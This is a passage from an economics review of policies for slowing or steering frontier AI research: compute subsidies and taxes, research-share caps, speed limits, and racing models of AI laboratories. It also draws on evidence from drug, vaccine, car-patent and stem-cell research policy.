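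The developer passes on some of the saving through a lower fine-tuning price. The firms then use more data, which improves their products, and consumers always gain. The gain can exceed the cost of the subsidy only if c_F + 2c_V is below a threshold, where c_F and c_V measure how steeply the costs of computing and of preparing data rise with the amount of data. When those costs are high, firms add little data even with the subsidy, so the government pays for much of the fine-tuning they would have done anyway.

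Even when costs are low, a subsidy can be too large. As the government pays a larger share of the cost, the net benefit rises, then falls, and eventually becomes negative, because firms do so much fine-tuning that the last improvements are worth less than they cost. Beijing pays up to 30% of firms' computing expenses and Shenzhen up to 50%. A rate that works in one market may be wasteful in another, and a wasteful subsidy can become worthwhile if computing gets cheaper.

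Qian and colleagues weigh the subsidy's cost against consumers' gains alone, so a subsidy that fails their test could still pass if firms' extra profits counted. Their result applies only loosely to a shift from training to inference, because fine-tuning is a form of training that helps existing AI spread, and the model leaves out the developer's own cost of running inference. The model also omits any rise in chip prices, and including one would make a subsidy look worse when supply is tight.

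### Compute prices and safety

A government may care more about the danger research creates than about the amount of research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how the price of compute affects safety. In its model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between improving performance and making their systems safe. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and a disaster harms everyone. When compute is more expensive, developers spend less on both performance and safety, which could make the outcome safer or more dangerous.

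Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. When the developers are identical, a higher price improves safety only if θ > α/β, where α is the percentage gain in safety from 1% more safety compute, β is the percentage gain in performance from 1% more performance compute, and θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ).

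If α and β are both 0.5, the turning point is θ = 1. With θ at 1.5, doubling all compute would worsen the odds by 16%, so a tax that made developers buy less would help. With θ at 0.5, doubling compute would improve the odds by 19%, so the same tax would do harm. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low where customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as with self-driving cars. They acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does.

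A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger by intensifying the race. In one of the paper's examples, where the favoured developer paid half price and θ was high, giving no subsidy was safest.

These results come from solving the model by computer at many chosen values rather than proving them. The case for a very large subsidy assumes that the developers want only to win a prize of fixed size. A developer that wanted a more powerful system for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance even if it had no serious rival left.

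### Taxing GPUs to fund safety research

Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and use the revenue to fund safety research. He leaves the question open, and his calculations cover how much to spend, not how to raise the money.

Jones starts from the value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million, or 180 times a person's yearly consumption. He multiplies this by a 1% risk of extinction and by a measure of how well spending reduces that risk, which he sets at 0.01 for a first estimate. By this calculation, society should spend about 1.8% as much on reducing the risk as it spends on consumption. In his fuller model, with no value placed on future generations, recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year across 10 million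 simulations. But in a third of the simulations it is zero, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

Even 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. A 20% tax on all of Anthropic's compute would raise roughly $8 billion a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending. A GPU tax could pay for a large research programme, but it probably couldn't raise the sums in Jones's model without a far larger base or a much higher rate.

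A tax on all chips would not change the balance between training and inference, because it falls equally on both. In the worked model with unlimited chips, a 20% tax would cut both by 46%. With a fixed stock, as in a shortage, the tax would raise money without cutting either or slowing research, because chip owners would have to lower their prices until laboratories took all the chips again.

The way the government spent the revenue could still slow research. If it used all the money to buy chips for safety work, safety researchers would end up with a sixth of the fixed stock, and training and inference would each lose a sixth of their chips. Gan examines whether customers or capability research should give up chips for this purpose, and warns that safety research is hard to tell apart from work that makes models stronger.

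Some economists oppose the tax altogether. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) criticizes a proposal that quickly gained support in the first half of 2026. Cato Institute (2026) quotes his conclusion that such a tax is "about as bad as a tax can be". Other businesses use AI to make their own products, so a tax on chips raises their costs before anyone buys a final product. This is a strong objection to taxing chips only to raise revenue. It is weaker if frontier research endangers people outside the industry, because the tax is then partly meant to discourage that research. Even then, a tax on research compute would be better targeted than one on every chip.

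The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that slowing AI conflicts with raising money, because the more a tax slows AI, the smaller its base becomes. In the worked model, the two goals conflict only at very high rates. With unlimited chips, revenue from a training tax rises until the rate reaches 100%, when training has fallen by three-quarters. The goals would conflict at lower rates if laboratories could relabel their research or move it abroad.

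Whether research should be taxed depends on its effects on other people. Jones thinks that AI laboratories' work has huge harms and benefits for others that the laboratories don't take into account. *GATE* includes an option to model the possibility that developers may invest too little in research because others share the benefits. A tax makes sense if the harm to others is greater than the benefits to them, and a subsidy makes sense if the benefits are greater. The worked model can't show which is the case, because it includes only what laboratories earn.

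## Formal models of slowing frontier research

A policy that cuts research compute by a known amount might delay stronger models by weeks or by years, and the delay might not make them safer. Economists have modeled both effects, sometimes in response to proposals to cap the share of compute that developers use for research. Their results depend on how fast compute grows, where safety comes from and how much rivals can see of each other's work.

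### How much a smaller research share delays progress

Gan models one laboratory that divides its compute among three uses. The model runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the laboratory puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and it reaches that end point in 18 months. Gan assumes these shares and takes the 18 months from a scenario by AI Futures Project.

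Capability F, which runs from 0 to 1, rises at the pace:

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the laboratory's total compute, x is the share it uses for capability research, and φ(F) measures how productive research is when the best model has capability F. Gan sets the exponent ε at 0.5, so a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its pace, and halving research compute slows it by only 29%.

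Reaching a given capability takes a fixed amount of accumulated research, however long the laboratory takes over it. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so research capacity, which grows with its square root, doubles every twelve. By month t, a laboratory at full speed has accumulated research in proportion to 2^(t/12) − 1, which comes to 1.83 after 18 months. A laboratory with a smaller research share accumulates it more slowly and finishes in month T, where:

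2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × (50%/x)^0.5

If the laboratory halves its research share to 25%, the right-hand side is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months, so the delay is 4.1 months. If compute did not grow, every stage would take 1.41 times as long and the delay would be 7.5 months. Compute growth shortens the delay because the slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The first row of this table is Gan's example, and the others apply the same equation to different policies.

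| Policy | Month of completion | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the research share to 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 months |
| Cut the research share to 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 months |
| Stop research for a year, then return to 50% | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Hold research compute at its starting amount | 31.7 | 13.7 months |

A year without any research delays the end by only about five months, because the laboratory has four times as many chips when research resumes. Holding research compute at a fixed amount delays the end more than three times as long as halving research's share of compute. Under the fixed amount, that share keeps falling as the laboratory grows, to about 6% by month 18.

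The delay also depends on the exponent, ε. Halving the research share would delay progress by 2.9 months if ε is 0.3 and by 5.4 months if ε is 1.

### Who should give up compute for safety research

A delay is useful in Gan's model only if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, defined as permanently losing control of AI. Some of the danger builds up each month a model is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger model. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both. Slower frontier research gives this knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also adds months of exposure to the models already in use.

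The catastrophe probabilities in Gan's model are assumptions, so its results are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also tries 25%. Gan bases the productivity of safety research on another judgement in that example, that strict regulation would cut the 75% to about 40%. The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked the output.

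Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. To compare the two sources, Gan measures the services that customers lose, either because they have fewer chips now or because better models reach them later. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety when safety already has about 15%, customers 35% and capability research 50%. Cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and a value of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

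| Source of the compute | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if its chips can later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from research removes more hazard than taking it from customers, because it also gives knowledge more time to accumulate. But it delays the end of research, and how much customers lose from that delay depends on whether the research chips can serve them afterwards. If they can, customers' share of compute jumps from 45% to 95% when research ends, and each month of delay postpones that increase, so it is better to take the compute from customers. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, the share stays at 45%. Customers then lose little from the delay, and the compute should come from research.

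Taking compute for safety research from customers causes the same loss as taking it from capability research when customers would receive 63.5% of compute after the period ends. If customers would receive more than that, the compute should come from their share, and if they would receive less, it should come from capability research.

This threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity. If it rose with the fourth root, the threshold would be 240%, which no customer share can reach, so the regulator should always take chips from research. If it rose with the power of three-quarters, the threshold would be 43%, and the regulator should take chips from customers even if none of the freed chips could serve them. Each chip taken from customers also loses more value as the regulator takes more, because their remaining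 chips are worth more.

If research already uses more than 64% of a laboratory's compute, it is the cheaper source even when all the research chips could later serve customers. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether its research share is that high. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, but Gan accepts that the rest is not all research and that the true research share could be below 64%.

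The timing of safety research matters more than whether its resources come from customers or capability research, at least when customers give up only a modest amount. If customers fund a constant extra share, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If they make the same total sacrifice but most of the safety work happens early, it falls to 51.0%. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance under the best schedule by less than one further percentage point. Early work is more effective because the knowledge it produces protects against all later risks, and because customers lose less when the laboratory has few chips and weaker models.

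### When rivals can slow down together

Gan models a single laboratory with no competitor and a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and one at which to advance its capability. A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, also between zero and one. Neither firm is in danger while both stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Pacing means both firms advance at speed g, and racing means both advance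 at full speed.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give a race the same value as the actual risks do.

| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the two values | Either racing or pacing can last |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can last, and permanent racing cannot |

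The lower value is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race together. If the danger is smaller than that, racing is better even for the two firms jointly, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. The upper value is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps going. When the danger is between the two values, a race can continue even though each firm would prefer that both slow down.

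In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of initial profit, two equal firms get 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down temporarily while its rival races gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced. Each firm therefore does best by copying the other.

Here, a firm that is sure its rival will slow down would rather slow down too, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described. An agreement that changed what each firm expected could therefore be enough for both to slow down.

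Secrecy can bring the prisoner's dilemma back. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before anyone notices. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 0.40, while breaking it is worth 0.345 if the rival responds at once and 0.417 if the rival never finds out. In this case, pacing survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh see a use for outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is.

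Firms may also doubt that their rivals are rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart once they stop, each watching for signs that the other has stopped. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. High trust makes it unlikely that two rational firms race forever. Very noisy monitoring can also keep a race going, because news that one firm has stopped reaches the other too late for it to respond.

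These results apply to two firms and leave out a third that joins later or copies the leaders. They also count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each choose a constant research share. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. When they choose separately, they finish in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

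In Gan's model, each laboratory goes too fast for two reasons: it bears only a third of the danger its speed creates, and it wants the prize for finishing first. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and neglect of other laboratories' losses would lead a laboratory to pass up a reduction of only 0.0075, so Gan attributes the rest of the forgone reduction to the prize. Removing the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%.

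However, Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose a 50% research share. The prize therefore accounts for the part of that share that the other forces don't explain, and Gan does not measure it separately. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that share.

The 69-month figure is also less believable than the direction of the result. By the delay equation above, it corresponds to a constant research share of about 0.06% while total compute grows nearly 3,000-fold. That is close to a halt in capability research at the start, and it extrapolates the square-root relation between compute and progress very far.

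A laboratory that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Safety requirements without a speed limit don't remove the reason to race either. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. Gan finds that perfect openness would work as well as the common rule. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would raise the danger at all three. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

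Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm splits a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more on speed and less on safety. With enough competition, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

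In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on risk depends on the number of competitors, because firms in a less crowded race may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous. In that case, a tax or cap that leaves each firm with less compute could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Jensen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the price of compute, but attributed it to how safety and performance respond to compute rather than to the number of competitors.

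The two models differ on what one firm can achieve alone. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' responses depend on how the prize works, and they may not slow down when one firm does. In both models, a rule that binds every firm could still be useful, and the first model helps explain why racing companies might ask for one.

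### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who can't see how a firm learns about its technology or how much of the harm the firm would bear. They assume that expansion can't be undone, and that the firm either suffers less than society if the technology turns out badly or gains disproportionately if it turns out well. They conclude that the rule that performs best in the worst case is a cap on how far the technology can advance by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

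Suppose a technology would bring society a gain of 10 if it proved safe and a loss of 30 if it proved harmful. Society should go ahead only if the chance of harm is below 25%. A firm that gets the same gain but bears a loss of only 5 would go ahead at any chance below about 67%. If that firm holds back, it must have learned that the chance of harm is at least that high, so society would want it to hold back too. A regulator can therefore set a maximum pace using its own information and let the firm choose to go more slowly.

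A tax could also make the firm stop at 25%, but the right amount depends on how much harm the firm expects to bear. In this example, where the firm bears a loss of 5, the right tax is 6.25. If the loss were 20, the right tax would be 2.5, and a tax of 6.25 would stop the firm from doing things that are good for society. A regulator that doesn't know the firm's loss can't choose the right tax, but it can still set the cap.

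A firm that privately learns that the chance of harm is 40% will still go ahead if the cap allows it, though the correct tax would have stopped it. The result concerns the worst case, so a regulator with good information about firms might do better with a tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, a speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace later. Under other rules, a firm might hold back or push ahead to influence the next rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't specify where to set the limit or how to enforce it, and they call the 2023 open letter for a pause on large AI experiments premature in hindsight.

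The theory combines development and deployment into one "technology level", so it can't show whether a regulator should limit research, limit use, or limit research while letting use grow.

### Learning by waiting or by use

The case for adopting a technology slowly depends on how people learn whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes and, by Gans's account, concludes that adoption should be gradual. Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) assumes instead that people learn about harms by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

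Both can be right about different dangers. If laboratory tests would reveal a fault within two years whether or not anyone used the system, waiting would avoid harm, but people would go without the system's benefits for those two years. If the fault would appear only after millions of people had used the system, waiting would delay both the benefits and the discovery of the fault. Wide use also does more damage if the harm is hard to reverse, so Gans's argument is strongest for harms that people can notice and correct.

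Learning from the passage of time need not conflict with learning from use, because a developer could pause frontier research while many people used existing models. But use of today's models may reveal little about dangers that appear only in stronger ones, and a developer can learn about those dangers only by building the stronger models.

### Taxes when developers disagree about risk

Taxes also fall short if developers differ in how dangerous they think their work is, a finding Gan attributes to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023).

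A charge that developers pay only if harm occurs has less effect on those who think harm is unlikely. Suppose a project would earn $500 million but has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A developer that agrees with this estimate expects to pay $1 billion and will drop the project. A developer that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay $100 million and will go ahead. The government could charge ten times the damage to stop the second developer, but the first would then expect to pay $10 billion and would abandon projects worth doing. After a large enough disaster, there might also be nobody able to pay.

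A tax on research compute avoids part of this problem, because every developer pays it in advance. But it most readily discourages developers who already think the research is dangerous to them, so it could leave the most confident developers with a larger share of frontier research. A cap binds all developers regardless of their beliefs.

### Limits on compute or limits on risk

A regulator could limit the risk of catastrophe directly and let the delay vary, whereas a cap on compute leaves that risk uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a ceiling of close to 1% on the monthly chance of catastrophe, together with a promise that no capability will arrive more than a year late.

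A regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. In the model, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety knowledge must halve the danger nearly six times. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, so no policy could keep both promises if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

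A laboratory could spend its first year on safety research alone and then follow the full-speed path a year late. Its compute would have quadrupled by then, so capability research would need only an eighth of the total instead of half, and most of the rest could still go to safety. Under a policy of this kind that guarantees both promises, customers would lose all the value of services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years.

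A risk ceiling would control the danger more directly, but an assessor would have to estimate the risk each month. Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. A regulator that limits compute only needs to see how developers use their chips, though that is also difficult.

### The assumptions behind the disagreements

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how safety improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's study of pacing, safety improves at a fixed speed, so more time always helps. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it comes from resources that firms divert from speed. Gan combines the two in a single-laboratory model, where half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself increase the danger, because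 people would spend longer with risky models without learning enough to make up for it. A policy that moved chips from research to customers would rely heavily on safety learning that needs no dedicated compute.

The racing models also include only the firms' gains and losses. The pace that is best for the firms jointly could be too fast for everyone else, whom a catastrophe would also harm, or too slow for customers who would benefit from better AI. Agreement among firms therefore isn't enough to show that a pace is right for society.

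Gan's models also assume that a rule would not affect the growth of compute, because companies order it far in advance. A rule that lasted several years could change those orders. If halving its research share also led a laboratory to double its compute every twelve months instead of every six, the delay would be 10.7 months rather than 4.1. If some of the research moved to an unregulated firm, the delay at the frontier would be shorter.

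## Evidence from research policy in other industries

Each of the models above assumes a value for how strongly research responds to sales, taxes and limits. Economists have measured such responses in other industries, usually by finding a policy that changed the rewards for one kind of research but not for similar kinds. Much of this evidence concerns medicines, because public records show which diseases companies are working on. Medicine is an imperfect guide to AI, mainly because a drug company can usually start more trials within a year or two, while an AI developer may have to wait longer for chips.

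### Policies that enlarge a market

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studies three American policies that come close to a subsidy for deployment. Each aimed to increase the use of existing vaccines. A fund set up in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for every infant, and in 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began to pay the whole cost of flu vaccination.

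Finkelstein counted new clinical trials, which test a vaccine in people, for six affected diseases and 26 unaffected ones from 1983 to 1999. She subtracted the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group, so that general growth in vaccine research would not count as an effect of the policies. Each affected disease gained 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, on top of the roughly 0.5 a year it had before. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted to the end of the data. Once a policy had been in place for seven years, each affected disease also gained 0.3 to 0.4 approved vaccines a year.

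The response was small in dollar terms. Companies spent about 6 cents more a year on vaccine trials for each extra dollar of annual sales they expected, whereas a laboratory in the worked model of a subsidy spends 30 cents of each extra dollar on training. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use grew by about 31 cents for each dollar of revenue growth between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but better models also raised its revenue, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of sales on research. The vaccine figure is also rough, because it averages the hepatitis B policy, which was expected to add $518 million a year in sales, and the flu policy, which was expected to add $98 million. If both policies led to the same number of extra trials, companies spent about 4 cents per extra dollar of expected sales on hepatitis B trials and 20 cents on flu trials.

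After the flu policy, vaccination among older people rose by at most 15 percentage points in eight years, and probably hardly at all beyond the existing trend. Yet flu trials went from none in 1983–86 to three a year in 1996–99, because companies invested based on the sales they expected. A subsidy for AI services carries a similar risk of speeding up frontier development without spreading the use of AI.

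The value of the extra research depended on how well the existing vaccine worked. The hepatitis B vaccine already worked in about 95% of people, so Finkelstein treats the $20 million a year spent on new trials as waste. The best flu vaccine worked in only 58%. She credits the flu policy with a nasal vaccine, approved in 2003, that worked in 85% of healthy adults. She values the improvement at $4.3 billion a year, more than the policy's direct benefits. AI models are closer to the flu case because they have plenty of room to improve, though people who fear stronger models would see that improvement as a harm.

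Finkelstein found no increase in animal testing or in patents, the earlier stages of research. Nearly all of the response in the first three years came from companies that already sold vaccines, which suggests they were moving ahead with candidates they had already developed. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a method that researchers have tried on small models but lacked the chips to try on a large one. If so, extra money would go first into larger training runs, the part of research that most concerns people who want to slow frontier development.

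### How closely research follows sales

A good drug enlarges its own market, so simply comparing sales with research can mistake effect for cause. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the baby boomers, which drug companies did not cause. They sorted drugs into 33 categories, worked out how much people of each age spent on each category, and calculated how much each market would have grown or shrunk from population and income changes alone. They compared those changes with the drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000. As the boomers reached middle age, approvals shifted from drugs for the young towards drugs for the middle-aged.

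A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics. It was also associated with an increase of about 4% in actual sales, so new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales, as training does in the worked model.

Drugs with an entirely new active ingredient responded at least as strongly, by 4% to 6%. This seems to conflict with Finkelstein's finding that early research did not respond. One possible reason is that companies can predict decades ahead that a population will age, while a government can reverse a vaccine policy at any time. Acemoglu and Linn infer from the timing of approvals that companies start research 10 to 20 years before the market grows. If that explanation is right, a subsidy that developers expect to last would do more for basic AI research than a temporary one.

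Later estimates of the response are smaller. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* estimates that a 10% larger market brings 2.5% more new drugs, and reports that most earlier estimates were around 5%. It isolates the effect of market size using national incomes and worldwide deaths from each group of diseases. Suppose a subsidy raised AI sales by 20%. The number of new products would rise by 20% if it kept pace with sales, by about 10% at the earlier estimates, and by about 5% at the paper's own estimate. Research spending could rise faster than the number of products, because each additional product may be harder to find.

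Insurance coverage can encourage drug research even when it requires large price cuts. China's national insurance scheme agreed to cover innovative drugs in return for such cuts. In *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared trials of these drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not affect, and found an increase of 0.56 trials per disease per year. A government that bought AI services in bulk might therefore encourage AI research even if it negotiated a discount.

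These drug studies all measure the market-size effect, which works against attempts to restrain training by subsidising deployment. But they measure it in an industry where research had room to grow. Finkelstein argues that extra vaccine trials mainly needed money and volunteers, which companies could find, and she saw no sign that these trials displaced trials for other diseases. These conditions resemble the worked model with unlimited chips, so the drug studies are a better guide to the effect of a deployment subsidy over several years than during a chip shortage.

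### Changing the direction of research

A policy can also change which products researchers work on without changing how much research is done. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested this with several decades of car patents from 80 countries. It classed patents for petrol and diesel engines as dirty and patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean. Car companies face different fuel prices because they sell in different countries. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones.

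Fuel taxes did this by changing which cars drivers wanted to buy, not by taxing engine research. The nearest AI policy would be a charge on using frontier models, which would make smaller or older models more attractive and give developers a reason to improve them. A tax on research compute would act more directly, but the car study did not test anything like it. Fuel taxes were also helped by the fact that a driver buys either a petrol car or an electric one, whereas AI customers may use frontier models and cheaper ones together.

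Companies tended to keep working on dirty technology if they had a long record in it or were surrounded by others doing the same. Because of this path dependence, the longer a government waits, the stronger its policy has to be. Aghion and colleagues simulated how large a carbon tax would have to be for clean technology to overtake dirty technology. In one simulation, fuel prices about 40% above the 2005 level were enough, but the change took about 15 years. AI developers have spent years learning how to train ever larger models, so they too may be slow to change direction. A government would also need a way to distinguish AI research on training from research on deployment. Aghion and colleagues could rely on patent offices, which already sort engine patents by type.

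The wait before a product earns money also affects the direction of research. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, studied cancer drugs, which companies usually have to show help patients live longer. Trials are fairly short for advanced cancer, because many patients die soon, but can take many years for treatments of early cancer or ways to prevent it. Patents normally run from an early stage of development, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug before copies appear.

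Budish and his colleagues compared private research across types and stages of cancer and found that companies favoured the cancers with short trials. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* quotes Williams describing more investment in drugs that take "a short time to complete". Budish and his colleagues estimated that this underinvestment lost American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone about 890,000 years of life. Companies invested much more than survival times would have predicted in cancers where regulators accept a quicker measure, such as blood counts for leukaemia, which suggests that the cause was delay rather than difficult science.

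Delay could matter even more for AI models because they have short commercial lives. If a model normally earned money for 18 months before a better one replaced it, a six-month wait for approval would remove a third of that time. Requiring this wait only for the strongest models would push developers towards weaker ones. The effect would shrink if every developer faced the same wait, because the replacement would also arrive six months late.

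### Subsidies that raise pay or move research

Extra money for research achieves less when researchers are scarce. Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the number of scientists and engineers changes little when their pay rises, at least for some years. He compared American government research spending with the pay that scientific staff reported in a large household survey. Pay rose significantly when spending rose, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, got no such increase, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a column about his findings.

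Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. A programme that officials credited with adding 150 researchers would then have added only 100 to 115. Higher pay also made research more expensive for companies that got no government money, so some of them did less of it. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer, 2001) examines the same problem by looking at universities, which limit how many new scientists there can be.

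Part of this money went to higher pay for researchers, because they were scarce. Chip owners captured the inference subsidy in the worked model in a similar way, but they took a larger share. Pay is probably a smaller part of the problem in AI, because compute is the largest cost at developers such as Anthropic.

Goolsbee's argument also applies in reverse. If a tax made laboratories want fewer researchers, some of the effect would be lower pay rather than fewer jobs, so frontier research would fall by less than one would expect from the tax alone. Lower pay would also make it easier for other employers to hire researchers. That would help a company making AI useful to hospitals, but it could also help a rival laboratory whose growth a government was trying to stop.

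Research can also move from one place to another. Minnesota introduced the first state tax credit for companies doing research in 1982, and by 2006, 32 American states had one. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson (2009) used state figures from 1981 to 2004 to study how companies' research in one state responded to the after-tax cost of research there and in other states. He allowed for lasting differences between states, such as their universities, and for changes in the national economy.

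When the cost of research in a state fell by 1%, research there eventually rose by about 2.5%. When the cost in other states fell by 1%, research in that state fell by about as much. The credits therefore moved research between states and left the national total essentially unchanged. About 60% of the shift came in the first year. Wilson's estimate of the national effect has a wide margin of error in some versions, but is close to zero in the most precise ones.

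A single state that taxed research compute would therefore probably lose research to other states without slowing it overall. Companies can already train a model in one state while their researchers live in another, so AI development may move even more easily than the research Wilson studied. The result does not show that a national tax would fail in the same way. Earlier studies of the federal research credit mostly found that a 1% fall in cost raised companies' research spending by at least 1%. Wilson leaves open how easily research moves between countries, which matters more for AI than how easily it moves between states.

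### The American limits on stem-cell money

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. They could still use private money for anything else, so the policy made research harder to fund without banning it.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) uses citations to measure the policy's effect. Scientists who build on a discovery normally cite it, so the number of later papers citing a field's early discoveries shows how fast the field is moving. The paper compares the change in American stem-cell research after 2001 with changes in research that the policy did not affect. American output was 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003,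 and it then shrank.

The recovery was uneven. Furman and colleagues attribute it to researchers at elite American institutions and to Americans who worked with partners abroad. They describe this as a strategic response, since only scientists with money or foreign contacts could get around the restriction. Governments provided some of the replacement money. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the federal limits increased total funding by prompting states, companies and donors to act. That would be hard to reconcile with a shortfall of more than a third in the early years, though it could be true of later ones.

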